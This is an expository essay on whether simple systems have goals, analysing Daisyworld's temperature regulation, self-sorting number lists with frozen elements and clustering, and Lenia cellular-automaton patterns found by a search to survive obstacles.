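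Above L = 1.36 only white daisies remain, and the planet warms as its sun brightens. At first the warmth helps the daisies, because their patches are still cooler than 22.5 °C. Once the patches are well past that temperature, further warming shrinks the white area, which darkens the planet and warms it more. At L ≈ 1.56 the white daisies no longer have a steady state, so they die out, and the planet's temperature jumps from about 31 °C to about 62 °C.

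Dimming the sun slightly doesn't bring the daisies back. A few white daisies on a bare planet are only 5 degrees cooler than the ground around them, so at 62 °C they can't grow. By the same equations, the sun's luminosity, L, has to fall to about 1.22 before they can spread again. *Daisyworld revisited* (Lenton and Lovelock, 2001) used a slightly stronger sun, which makes its values of L about 4% lower, and found collapse at about 1.5 and recovery at about 1.16. Between those values the planet has two attractors, one with life and one without.

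Lenton and Lovelock also measured how much regulating the temperature helps the daisies survive. Daisies of the same colour as the ground, which cannot affect the temperature, survive from L = 0.74 to 1.11. Black and white daisies together survive from L = 0.68 to 1.50, a range more than twice as wide.

To test recovery, they killed half the daisies at each level of brightness. Over most of the range, the resulting change in temperature shrank to about a third of its initial size within two cycles of the population equations. Near L = 1.35 this took 11 cycles, and beyond that point the same loss destroyed all life. Wood and colleagues describe a version of the model that spreads the daisies over a grid. Making random squares infertile hardly affected the temperature until about 41% were barren, when the living areas broke up into separate patches.

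### The goal and the growth curve

While both kinds of daisy are present, the planet's temperature falls from about 26 °C to 19 °C as the sun brightens, so Daisyworld's goal can't be to keep the planet at 22.5 °C. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* also points out that the planet isn't at the best temperature for growth. Only the temperatures of the patches stay constant, and neither kind of daisy is at its optimum. "Keeping the planet habitable" fits the behaviour better, though it is much less precise.

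No part of the model stores a target temperature for the planet. Watson and Lovelock wrote that the daisies restore their local temperatures even though "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system". In this respect Daisyworld resembles the rain-fed lake, but it looks like a thermostat in its response to a lasting change. The patches stay at 17.5 °C and 27.5 °C under a permanently brighter sun, whereas lasting extra rain deepens the lake.

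This is because a population keeps growing as long as births exceed deaths, even slightly, and settles only when the two are equal. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, calls this integral control, in which the response depends on the error accumulated over time. In Hammel's law for body temperature, the response depends on the present error, so some error must remain to sustain the response. A system that returns to exactly the same value after a permanent change may therefore have no set point.

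Every daisy's growth curve peaks at 22.5 °C. If the modeller changed this optimum to 30 °C, the patches would settle at 25 °C and 35 °C, so the optimum is something like a set point with a copy in each daisy. However, the growth curve alone doesn't determine where the planet's temperature settles. When Watson and Lovelock added white clouds over the black daisies, so that both kinds cooled the planet, the white daisies died out and the black ones held the planet below the optimum. Arthur (2026) explains in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that without clouds, black daisies on their own can hold the planet above the optimum, because they spread until the heat they cause limits their growth.

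Watson and Lovelock chose the optimum temperature themselves. They defended the shape of the growth curve by saying that all living things grow best at some intermediate temperature, which is reasonable. Boyle's criticism is harder to answer. He argues that the control is built into the model's assumptions, because the daisies that gain an advantage are always the ones that correct the temperature. If white daisies preferred colder conditions than black ones, they could cool the planet, benefit from the cold and then cool it further. Daisyworld therefore shows that regulation without foresight is possible, but it gives no reason to expect it on a planet with different organisms.

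### Planets do not reproduce

Natural selection explains why animals have feedback that keeps a variable steady, because individuals with better control left more offspring. Dawkins objected that the Earth can't have evolved regulation this way, since it has no offspring and no population of rival planets. The derivation above still holds, because it needs only daisies that grow at different rates, but the objection does affect whether regulation is the planet's purpose. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, point out that nothing in Daisyworld selects among biospheres, so they class its feedback as a side effect of selection among daisies. The planet therefore has no goals on the view that past selection determines a system's goals.

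Several replies try to avoid relying on reproduction. Doolittle made a similar objection in 1981 but has since changed his mind, and in *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025) he argues that selection can also favour whatever lasts longest. All known life descends from one ancestral cell, which must once have had competitors. The competitors' descendants died out, and Doolittle thinks the ancestral cell's descendants survived partly because they were diverse and could exchange genes. Hermida and Okasha accept that selection can act through survival alone, but reply that the competitors' lineages died out too early for their loss to explain regulation that arose much later.

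Arthur does not require a population either. In his account, a single system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. He illustrates this with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce a given phrase. If each correct letter stays in place, the same lock produces the phrase in about ten minutes, without making any copies of itself. On Daisyworld, the albedo varies at random as daisies are born and die, and the albedos that suit the daisies last.

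The lock shows that a single object can accumulate improvements, but Arthur's conditions may be too easy to meet. A marble in a gently shaken bowl seems to satisfy them, since its position varies, it stays longest near the bottom, and it doesn't jump far. Arthur says his approach adds little to the analysis of Daisyworld, where counting the daisies is enough. He thinks it will be more useful for the real Earth, whose albedo isn't a simple sum.

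Another reply starts from the mass extinctions in Earth's history. Timothy Lenton and colleagues proposed in 2018 that life repeatedly comes close to collapse and then settles into a new arrangement. Stable arrangements last longest, so we should expect to find ourselves in one. Arthur adds that this can produce cumulative improvement only if something carries over, such as species that survive the collapse. Boyle asks why none of the collapses ended all life. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, life would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them.

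For their main argument, about what selection explains, Hermida and Okasha borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober in which every child in a class is good at music. Each child may have had years of training, or the school may have admitted only children who passed a music exam. The exam would explain why the class contains these children instead of others, but not how any of them became musical. Natural selection works like the exam, whereas a story of collapse and recovery explains how one biosphere changed, as training explains how a child became musical. They add that with only one biosphere, nobody can tell whether it survived because of its feedback or by luck, just as one toss can't show whether a coin is biased.

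They don't deny that repeated collapse could have made the Earth more stable, but they argue that this wouldn't be Darwinian selection and so wouldn't give the planet adaptations. That seems right, and it means that Daisyworld still regulates its temperature but has no history that could make this the planet's purpose. The striped tissue differs because a fitness function scored the whole sheet of cells.

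### Cheats and changing optima

Dawkins's second objection was that a daisy that made no pigment would save energy and still benefit from the climate that the others maintained. *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems* describes the general worry that if regulation depends on altruism, cheats will eventually destroy it.

Lovelock tested this by adding cheats, grey daisies that grew faster because they produced no pigment. In Lenton and Lovelock's comparison, life with the cheats lasted over the same range of solar brightness as before. Grey daisies do well when the temperature is close to ideal, but otherwise black or white daisies have the advantage and bring the temperature back towards the ideal. Wood and colleagues explain that the original daisies were not altruists, since a daisy's colour benefits the daisy itself. They also call this a special case, uncommon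 in the real world, because the same trait helps both the individual and the planet.

Regulation is less secure when the preferred temperature can change. In 1991 Keeling introduced a plant that was as dark as the black daisies but grew best at 33 °C. It displaced the black daisies on the warm patches and heated the planet until the white daisies died, and eventually everything else did too. In *Darwinian Daisyworld*, Robertson and Robinson (1998) let the daisies' optimum shift toward the prevailing temperature, and the planet lost its ability to regulate because daisies that adapted to the heat could grow without cooling the planet.

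Lenton and Lovelock objected that such daisies could flourish near absolute zero. When they made growth weaker the further the optimum moved from an ideal value, life survived from L = 0.51 to 2.32, more than twice the original range. But the temperature was much less steady. When they varied the sun's brightness slightly, a dead planet's temperature swung on average about five times as much as the original Daisyworld's, but only 1.4 times as much as the adapting version's. Adaptation helped the daisies survive partly by making regulation less necessary.

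If colour and preferred temperature both evolve, the result depends on which changes faster. Wood and colleagues report that in a model by Williams and Noble, regulation failed when colour evolved much more slowly than preferred temperature. When colour evolved much faster, regulation held the planet at one temperature for a while, collapsed as the sun brightened, and then resumed at a higher temperature. In another model, cheats evolved on their own, such as dark daisies that had come to prefer heat. They spread while the population was large and ruined the climate. Regulation then recovered from areas that happened to contain no cheats, and the cycle repeated every few hundred generations.

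McDonald-Gibson, Dyke and colleagues (2008), in *Environmental regulation can arise under minimal assumptions*, removed the preset optimum. Their simulation has one shared resource, on a scale from 0 to 100, and about 1,000 organisms that can live at any level between 15 and 85. Each organism inherits a preferred level and a tendency either to raise or to lower the resource. Because they all share the resource, an organism gains practically no advantage over the others by changing it. Meanwhile, an outside influence slowly pushes the resource from 0 toward 100.

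The population still held the resource steady for long periods, with rapid jumps between levels. At each level, two main groups with slightly different preferences pushed the resource in opposite directions. This depended on the organisms changing the resource faster than they could adapt to it. The modellers chose the limits of the habitable range, but the levels at which the resource settled within it emerged during the run.

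## Lists of numbers that sort themselves

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for goals in the short programs that computer science students learn for putting a list of numbers in order. They wanted a system so transparent that nobody could attribute its behaviour to an undiscovered mechanism, which is always possible with real tissue. Their biological model is the tadpole, whose facial features move to the correct positions as it turns into a frog, even if an experimenter has scrambled them. In the simulation, each number stands for a cell or an organ, and its value determines its proper place along the body.

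### A rule for each number

In the ordinary version of these programs, a single controller has access to the whole list and moves the numbers. Bubble sort goes along the list from the left, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until no swaps are needed. Insertion sort keeps a sorted section at the left end and moves each new number leftward into its place there. Selection sort finds the smallest unplaced number and swaps it into the next position.

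Zhang and colleagues removed the controller and gave each number its own rule, with all the numbers acting in parallel. Under the bubble rule, a number swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller. The insertion rule allows swaps only to the left, and only once everything to the left is in order. Under the selection rule, each number stores a target position, initially the far left of the list. If the number in that position is larger, the two swap, however far apart they are. If it is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

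All three rules sorted lists of 100 numbers from random starting orders. The bubble and insertion rules needed about as many swaps as the ordinary programs, while the selection rule needed about 11 times as many. The researchers also counted comparisons, because sensing uses energy in a real cell too. By that measure, the bubble and insertion rules were more efficient than the ordinary programs, probably because a number stops making comparisons once it reaches its place.

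### Frozen numbers

Real cells can be damaged, so the researchers froze up to three numbers in a list. A movable frozen number never starts a swap, but other numbers can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is. After each run the researchers counted the errors, meaning the numbers that were smaller than the one on their left. These are the averages over 100 runs for two of the rules:

| Rule | Type of frozen number | One frozen | Two frozen | Three frozen |
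|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Selection | Movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble | Immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection | Immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

All three rules left fewer errors than the ordinary programs did. Of the three, the bubble rule performed best with movable frozen numbers and worst with immovable ones, and the selection rule showed the opposite pattern.

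The results for immovable numbers follow from how far the other numbers can move at once. Under the bubble rule, numbers move only by swapping with a neighbour, so they cannot pass an immovable number, and each side of it sorts separately. The largest number on the left then usually exceeds the immovable one, and the smallest on the right is usually below it, which makes about two errors per immovable number. Under the selection rule, numbers can jump over an immovable one, so the others end up in order and the immovable number causes one error by being in the wrong place.

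A single movable frozen number doesn't stop the bubble rule from sorting the list, because its neighbours swap it into place. Two such numbers can get stuck side by side in the wrong order, since neither can start the swap.

### Delayed gratification

Zhang and colleagues were especially interested in how a list gets past a frozen number. The study calls the ability to move away from a goal temporarily and gain by it later delayed gratification, and follows the psychologist William James in treating it as a sign of intelligence. Two magnets separated by a piece of wood lack this ability, because neither ever moves away from the other to go around the wood. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation 1 between Gunnar Babcock, Daniel McShea, Mark Solms, and Michael Levin*, Levin said that a list facing a broken number becomes less sorted for a while, goes around it and then gets where it needs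 to go, although nothing in the program provides for this. His description overstates how well lists with immovable numbers did, since on average they never finished in perfect order.

The researchers measured a list's sortedness as the percentage of its numbers that are larger than the one to their left, counting the first number as correct. When sortedness falls and then rises again, the delayed gratification is

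D = (gain − loss) / loss

A list that loses 10 percentage points and then gains 15 therefore scores 0.5.

Under the bubble rule, the average score was 0.24 with no frozen numbers, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. Under the insertion rule, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Zhang and colleagues point out that a random walker also sometimes moves away from its goal, so they looked for backtracking that depends on obstacles. They think these figures show it. The selection rule had the highest scores but no clear trend. The ordinary bubble and insertion sorts also showed the trend, so it doesn't depend on giving each number its own rule.

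### Does the list really retreat?

The answer depends on how we measure progress. The table below follows the list 2 4 1 3 as it sorts itself under the bubble rule, with nothing frozen. This calculation isn't in the study, but it is easy to check by hand. One column counts the neighbours in the right order, which is what sortedness measures. The other counts all the pairs, neighbours or not, in which the larger number comes first. The list starts with three of these: 2 and 1, 4 and 1, and 4 and 3.

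| List | Neighbours in the right order | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 | 0 |

Swapping 4 and 1 lowers sortedness from 75% to 50% by the first count. Sortedness then climbs to 100%, so the list scores 1 for delayed gratification. By the second count, that swap and every later one bring the list closer to sorted.

The second count can never rise under the bubble rule. When two neighbours swap, their order changes relative to each other but not to any other number. Each swap of an out-of-order neighbouring pair therefore lowers the count by exactly one, whether or not the list contains frozen numbers.

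The study's figures fit this. A hundred numbers make 4,950 pairs, and in a random list about half of them are out of order, so sorting by swapping neighbours should take about 2,475 swaps. The reported averages are 2,449 for the bubble rule and 2,483 for the insertion rule. This also explains why removing the controller did not change the number of swaps in these two sorts.

The number of out-of-order pairs measures distance from the goal better than sortedness does, because it equals the number of swaps remaining. The list 2 4 1 3 starts three swaps from being sorted, and after the supposed retreat it is two swaps away.

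A defender of the study could reply that nothing would count as a detour by this standard. A hiker who walks around a lake gets further from the far shore in a straight line, and we call the route a detour even though every step shortens the remaining walk. But the hiker gives up a move that looks more direct, and the bubble rule offers no such alternative in 2 4 1 3. It allows only one swap, because the 4 and the 1 are the only neighbours out of order. The rule doesn't respond to sortedness, so nothing is pulling the list toward higher sortedness when sortedness falls.

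Zhang and colleagues illustrate going around a frozen number with a short list in which the 3 can't move to third place, so it moves to fourth. Sortedness then falls until the 5 and the 6 swap. One list that fits this description is 1 2 4 5 6 3, with the 4 frozen. It becomes 1 2 4 3 6 5 and then 1 2 4 3 5 6. The number of neighbouring pairs in the correct order goes from four to three and back to four, while the total number of out-of-order pairs falls from three to two to one. The example uses the selection rule, which is the only rule that gives numbers target positions. It is also the rule whose backtracking didn't depend on frozen numbers.

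The rise from 0.24 to 0.37 still shows that frozen numbers affect how a list gets sorted, and that gains in sortedness become larger relative to the losses before them. The researchers describe this as more backtracking, but a higher score could also come from smaller losses. A path can also depend on obstacles without there being a goal, since a stream winds more when there are more rocks in its bed. When an immovable number blocks the way under the bubble rule, the list stays blocked, just as the magnets do.

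The neuroscientist Karl Friston discussed the study with Levin and Goldstein in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*. He suggested describing sorting as minimizing an energy function, a quantity that works like height on a landscape. In his view, describing the process in terms of goals can be useful but is optional. He offered the sum of squared differences between neighbours as a possible energy function, but a list in reverse order scores as low as a sorted one. The number of out-of-order pairs does work, and it makes the sorting list closely resemble the marble in the bowl.

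### Can a rule without feedback pursue a goal?

Zhang and colleagues describe their rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback". The rules include no check on whether a swap succeeded and no measure of how sorted the list is. The researchers find it significant that goal-seeking appears anyway. They suggest that the lack of monitoring helps, because a program that monitored its progress might not have let the list become less sorted along the way.

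But the bubble rule does involve feedback in the ordinary sense. The rule compares a number with a neighbour and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, which changes the result of the next comparison. If the swap fails, the next comparison gives the same result and the rule calls for the swap again. A sort without feedback would be a fixed series of swaps, such as "second and third, then first and second", prepared in advance for one list, and it would leave most other lists unsorted.

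The bubble rule neither has nor needs feedback about the list as a whole. If every number is larger than the one to its left, the whole list is in order, so numbers that respond only to their neighbours can't all stop moving before the list is sorted unless some of them are frozen. The goal is easy to state and check. No number stores the finished list, but the programmers gave each one an instruction to keep smaller numbers on its left.

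If someone reshuffles a sorted list, it sorts itself again under the bubble rule, because the rule has no memory and the reshuffled list is just another starting point. In Nagel's terms, the list is both plastic and persistent.

Under the selection rule, the list may fail to recover. In the finished list 1 2 3, each number's stored target is the place it occupies. Suppose someone rearranges the list to 3 1 2 and the 2 acts first. The smaller 1 is in second place, so the 2's target moves to third place, where the 2 already is. The 1 then swaps with the 3, which gives 1 3 2. The 3's target is third place, but the number there is smaller, so they don't swap and the list stays in the wrong order. The list recovers less reliably under this rule than under the bubble rule, even though the bubble rule stores no targets.

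In the conversation with Levin and McShea, the neuroscientist Mark Solms argued that recovery is not enough, and that an agent also has to register how well or badly it is doing so that it can change its mind. Solms accepted that a sorting list finds a novel solution to a problem, but not that feeling plays any part in it. Solms also hesitated to call an object an agent if its behaviour is entirely predictable. The philosopher Gunnar Babcock disagreed, saying that a fully deterministic system can still be an agent and that predictability is a separate question. Babcock's point removes one objection to saying that the lists have goals, but the lists still lack the monitoring that Solms asked for, because each number follows a fixed rule that checks only whether it is larger or smaller than another.

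### Clustering in mixed lists

Because each number had its own rule, the researchers could mix two rules in one list, assigning them to the numbers at random, much as biologists mix cells from different animals in one embryo. The mixed lists still sorted themselves. During sorting, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster, although neither rule refers to which rule another number follows.

The researchers measured clustering as the proportion of numbers whose neighbour follows the same rule. This proportion is about 0.5 at the start, because the rules are assigned at random, and then rises during sorting. It falls back to about 0.5 by the end, because the values determine the final order and are unrelated to the rules. The researchers also ran control lists in which the numbers had two different labels but all followed the same rule.

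| Mix of rules | Peak clustering | Control peak | When the peak came | Peak with repeated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% of the way through | 0.69 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% | 0.63 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% | 0.71 |

The control peaks are above 0.5 even though only chance is at work, presumably because a proportion that fluctuates around 0.5 will be well above it at some point in a long run. The control peak is therefore a fairer baseline than 0.5. The effect is clearest for selection and insertion, whose peak is 0.12 above the control peak. For bubble and insertion the difference is only 0.04, which is as large as the standard deviation among control runs. Zhang and colleagues report that the differences from the controls are statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but it is smaller than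 a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

The researchers first hypothesized that the rules work at different speeds. The selection rule sorts a list in about 1,100 swaps, less than half as many as either of the other rules. Numbers that follow it would reach their places early and collect there until the slower numbers arrived and separated them.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues used lists with ten copies of each value from 1 to 10. Fives that follow the same rule, for example, can then stay together without breaking the sorted order. In both mixes that included the selection rule, clustering rose and stayed high to the end. In the mix of bubble and insertion, which are about equally fast, clustering peaked 13% of the way through. The researchers accept that the difference in speed can explain the clustering.

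Even so, they write that the numbers act as though they had a strong affinity for their own kind, and they treat clustering as an implicit goal alongside the explicit goal of sorting. In his conversation with Friston on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin compared clustering to a hidden motivation that nobody could find by reading the steps of the program. He also said that the numbers tend to cluster more when values can repeat. Final clustering was higher with repeated values, but peak clustering was lower in two of the three mixes.

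If clustering were a goal, we would expect a list to restore its clusters after a disturbance. But if someone broke up the clusters among the fives in a finished list, they would stay broken up, because none of the three rules ever swaps one five with another. Under the bubble rule, by contrast, a list does restore its sorted order after a disturbance. Differences in how fast the rules move numbers are enough to explain why the clusters form.

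In another experiment, one rule sorted the numbers upward while the other sorted them downward. The lists began at about 50% sortedness and settled at 42.5% when bubble sorted downward and selection upward, 73.7% when bubble sorted upward and insertion downward, and 38.3% when selection sorted downward and insertion upward. The researchers compare this to a contest that ends in an equilibrium. None of the rules is designed to produce 42.5% sortedness, so if we count every state that a system settles into as its goal, the first list has a goal that its programmers didn't intend and that isn't in the rules its numbers follow.

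### Criticism

vladiim, in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a post on a technology forum, takes up an objection that Brett Hall made in a podcast. Hall (2026), in *Ep 259*, was responding to Levin's claims about surprises in well-known algorithms. The objection is that once each number acts on its own, the researchers are no longer studying the familiar algorithm. They are studying a system of many interacting agents, and researchers have known since the Game of Life that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. On this view, it is no surprise that agents with different rules separate into groups.

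This is a fair objection to presenting the clustering as a hidden ability of bubble sort, because a list under central control can't contain numbers that follow different rules. But Zhang and colleagues say openly that they changed the algorithms, and the trend in delayed gratification also appears in the ordinary versions. It also isn't obvious that agents with different rules must separate, since those following bubble sort and insertion sort barely do.

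Zhang and colleagues answer part of this criticism in advance. They write that "there is no magic here", since everything that happens follows from the rules, and they acknowledge that simple rules are well known to produce unexpected behaviour. But they also claim to have found properties that a system actively seeks to maximize, which an engineer would need to predict before building it. The difference in speed undermines this further claim, because the numbers can cluster without seeking anything.

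Others have rebuilt parts of the experiment informally. *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, a web page unconnected to the researchers, lets visitors watch lists with frozen numbers and mixed rules. *Context Completes the Rule*, a programming notebook, shows that bubble sort's swap rule still sorts a list without a central controller. Such demonstrations support the basic result that the rules work but are no substitute for repeating the measurements of delayed gratification and clustering.

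Zhang and colleagues also predict that if someone mixed stem cells from two species of flatworm in one body, patches of tissue belonging to each species would form, even if the cells had no special molecules for sticking to their own kind. Biologists could test this, but they would need to check whether the two kinds of cell move or divide at different speeds. If the speeds differ, patches could form for the same reason as the clusters in the lists, without any tendency of the cells to seek out their own species.

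## Moving patterns in cellular automata

A moving pattern in a cellular automaton has no fixed parts, unlike a list being sorted, which contains the same numbers throughout. If a pattern 40 cells long moves two cells per step, it occupies an entirely new set of cells after 20 steps, and only the arrangement persists. In Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, some of these arrangements re-form after damage, which makes them candidates for having a goal.

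### The rule

In the rule that Chan (2018) gives in *Lenia*, each step begins with a weighted average of the cell values A over a disc around the cell x:

U(x) = Σ K(n) A(x + n)

The weights K, known as the kernel, add up to 1. In the simplest kernel they form a ring. They are zero at the cell itself, highest halfway to the edge of the disc and zero again at the edge. A growth function then turns the average into a change:

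G(U) = 2 exp(−(U − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

Growth is 1 when the average equals μ and approaches −1 as the average moves away from μ in either direction. The number σ determines how quickly it falls. Finally, every cell adds a small fraction of its growth to its value:

new A(x) = A(x) + Δt · G(U(x)), cut off at 0 and 1

Orbium, a disc-shaped pattern that glides across the grid, exists at μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.016. At these values, growth is positive only when the average is between about 0.131 and 0.169. At the usual Δt of 0.1, a fully bright cell goes dark in ten steps if its average stays far outside that range. Empty regions stay empty because a value can't fall below zero.

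### How a pattern holds together and moves

The band between 0.131 and 0.169 provides feedback. In a perfectly uniform sheet of cells updated in very small steps, values above the band fall to 0.169, values within it rise to 0.169, and values below it fall to zero. The upper limit therefore works like a set point, and the lower limit is a threshold for survival.

Cells in a compact, non-uniform pattern also fade when their surroundings are too full or too empty. Every cell follows the same rule, whether it is a bright cell in the middle of the pattern or a dark one far away. The rule does not describe a disc, and the grid does not label the cells that currently belong to the pattern.

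The pattern moves when dark cells just ahead of it have averages inside the band and brighten, while cells at the back fade. In a perfectly round pattern, cells would brighten or fade equally on every side, so the pattern would stay in place. Chan noticed that travelling patterns differ between front and back, and hypothesized that symmetry makes patterns stable while asymmetry makes them move. Chan describes the exact mechanisms of self-regulation in Lenia as not well understood.

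There is better evidence that the patterns recover. Chan edited some slightly lopsided patterns to be perfectly symmetrical. They stayed symmetrical until slightly disturbed, for example by a one-degree rotation, and then slowly became lopsided again. Chan also shrank an Orbium to about a twelfth of its width in cells and enlarged the coarse copy, which smoothed back into the original shape.

### A search for patterns that survive obstacles

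When two Orbium patterns collide, they may bounce off each other or merge, but one or both may also vanish, or the collision may set off unlimited growth. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) report in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* that Orbium and other moving patterns found by hand are often destroyed when they hit an obstacle. The researchers wanted to find sturdier patterns automatically.

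The obstacles occupy a second layer of the grid, and a fixed rule removes any part of a pattern that overlaps them. A pattern can't detect an obstacle from a distance, so it can respond only to the damage, which the researchers compare to touch.

The search adjusted 130 numbers in the update rule, which combines ten kernels, as well as the starting pattern. It began with 40 random settings and recorded where each pattern's centre of mass was after 50 steps. It then repeated the following procedure 120 times:

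1. Choose a target point, usually a little beyond the points that earlier patterns reached.
2. Take the earlier setting whose pattern came closest to that point, and in most rounds mutate it.
3. Improve the setting by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error and then changes all the numbers so as to reduce it.
4. Record the new setting and the point its pattern reaches.

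The error is the difference between the grid after 50 steps and a small disc drawn at the target. A pattern that arrives late, spreads out or vanishes therefore has a large error. Obstacles lie at random positions in the right half of the grid, so a pattern with a target there has to get past them.

*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, reports the effects of removing parts of this method. Replacing gradient descent with random mutation made the search perform much worse. Scattering the targets evenly over the grid reduced the number of moving patterns it found from 486 to 110. Removing the obstacles led to faster patterns that were much less likely to survive obstacles later.

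### Testing for "sensorimotor agency"

Hamon and colleagues define a sensorimotor agent as a system that forms its own body, maintains itself as an individual and behaves effectively in its environment. They turned this definition into three tests. The pattern must remain a single compact object when left alone for 2,000 steps, with its total mass (the sum of its cell values) staying fairly steady. It must travel more than 100 cells. It must also survive at least 95% of 50 runs with 24 obstacles on the grid, one of them directly in its path.

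Nine of the ten runs of the search found at least one such pattern. In total, the search found 486 moving patterns, and 261 of them passed the obstacle test. Random search, with the same number of simulations (about 117,000), found 30, and 20 of them passed.

The search found 13 times as many passing patterns as random search did, but the share of moving patterns that passed was higher for random search, at 67% against 54%. Two of the ten runs produced 183 of the 261 successes. Later settings in a run descend from earlier ones, so these are not 261 independent discoveries.

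The advantage of the search is clearer in conditions that it never included. The researchers took the ten fastest patterns from each source that had passed the obstacle test, and measured how often they survived:

| Test | Search with targets | Random search | Found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 still obstacles | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 48 still obstacles | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 97% | 42% | 2% |
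| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 71% | 13% | 0% |
| Obstacles moving 3 cells per step | 32% | 7% | 0% |
| Random noise in every update, strength 1.0 | 32% | 44% | 70% |
| Random noise in every update, strength 1.4 | 3% | 18% | 56% |

The tie on still obstacles is expected, because the researchers chose only patterns that had already passed a test with still obstacles. It does show that some patterns found by hand are less fragile than Orbium. With moving obstacles, the new patterns do far better than those found by hand. Speed alone doesn't explain this, since equally fast patterns from the search without obstacles were less robust.

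In the noise tests, by contrast, the hand-found patterns survived best. Training against obstacles made patterns good at recovering from local damage, but it did not make them sturdier in general.

Hamon and colleagues also drew walls, corners and dead ends. The patterns could usually find a way through, but some well-placed obstacles destroyed them.

### When is it still the same pattern?

The obstacle test checks that something compact and lasting is there at the end, but it doesn't compare that object's shape with the original or require it to be moving. The high speeds of the best patterns among obstacles show that they did keep moving, but in principle a pattern could pass by turning into something else.

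A Game of Life glider shows how this can happen. One of its phases has a row of three cells, a cell above the right end, and another above that in the middle column. If we delete the top cell and apply the rule by hand, we get:

```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3
. . O .    . . O .    . O O .    . O O .
O O O .    . O O .    . O O .    O . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .
```

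The ring in step 3 is compact and never changes again, but it isn't a glider. By contrast, if we leave the glider whole and switch on a stray cell directly above its top cell, with one empty square between them, the stray cell dies in the next step and the glider continues as usual.

Randall Beer, who has studied gliders as simple models of living things, made this kind of comparison systematic. Hamon and colleagues explain that he used "cognitive domain", a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, for the share of all possible perturbations that a pattern can undergo without disintegrating. In the Game of Life, researchers can list every perturbation that a small pattern could receive from its immediate surroundings. Such studies suggest that glider-like patterns are quite fragile. Lenia allows far too many perturbations to list, so Hamon and colleagues tested a sample.

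The size of the cognitive domain depends on what counts as the same individual. The glider survived losing its top cell if any stable remnant counts, but not if it has to regain its shape and motion. The stricter standard seems right for judging goals, because otherwise almost any stable outcome would count as success. Cool and colleagues' numerical measure of the distance between Lenia patterns is one way to apply this standard.

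We can't tell two copies apart by shape alone. In one collision Chan describes, two Orbium meet and only one emerges. We might identify the survivor by tracing a continuous path back to one of the originals, but if their cells have merged, there may be no good way to decide which one survived. The simulation runs the same either way, because its rule updates cells without tracking individual patterns.

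### What the search asked for

During the search, a pattern had to place a compact mass at a target point after 50 steps. The researchers then kept patterns that lasted 2,000 steps and survived obstacles. Reaching the target was the researchers' goal. The finished rule does not include the target point, and a pattern keeps moving after passing it.

The patterns don't return to their original direction after a disturbance either. The kernels treat all directions alike, so if an obstacle turns a pattern by 30 degrees and the pattern then regains its shape, nothing in the rule turns it back, and it continues on the new course. The pattern shows what Nagel calls persistence in keeping its shape, but not in reaching a destination.

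Shape is the best candidate for a goal that belongs to the pattern itself. Hamon and colleagues found that the best patterns usually formed even when they added heavy noise to the starting state, and they suggest that the rule encodes a target shape. That shape is an attractor of the rule, not a stored picture. Not every starting state leads to it, and small or perfectly symmetrical discs often died out.

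The patterns do some things that the search did not reward. Although each pattern developed alone, several kinds can touch a copy of themselves without merging. Others travel in pairs, separate briefly at an obstacle and come together again. Occasionally a collision produces a third pattern, which then behaves like the other two. Chan had not yet found self-replication in Lenia, but *Continuous Game of Life* (2026) reports patterns that both move and replicate in a simpler continuous system.

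Hamon and colleagues suspect that patterns stay separate because the search penalized excessive growth, so the rule suppresses extra material even when it belongs to a neighbour. If so, their separation is a side effect of a limit on size, much as clustering in the sorting lists is a side effect of speed. It is less surprising that patterns regrow after an experimenter erases part of them, because obstacles also erase whatever touches them and the search had therefore already favoured patterns that recover from such damage.

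It is harder to say whose goal survival is. The search rewarded survival only because a pattern has to exist to be at the target. A pattern's survival can also easily serve another system's goal. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) trained a program that adds or removes small amounts of material on a Lenia grid. They rewarded it for keeping the total mass near a set amount and penalized it for each intervention. The program learned to create patterns that maintain themselves, although they had not rewarded it for doing so.

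A second program learned to steer existing patterns. It often gave a pattern a brief push and then left it to continue in the new direction. The desired direction is an input to the program, and the pattern does not store it. People could guide patterns through a maze by changing that input, though contact with the walls destroyed some patterns.

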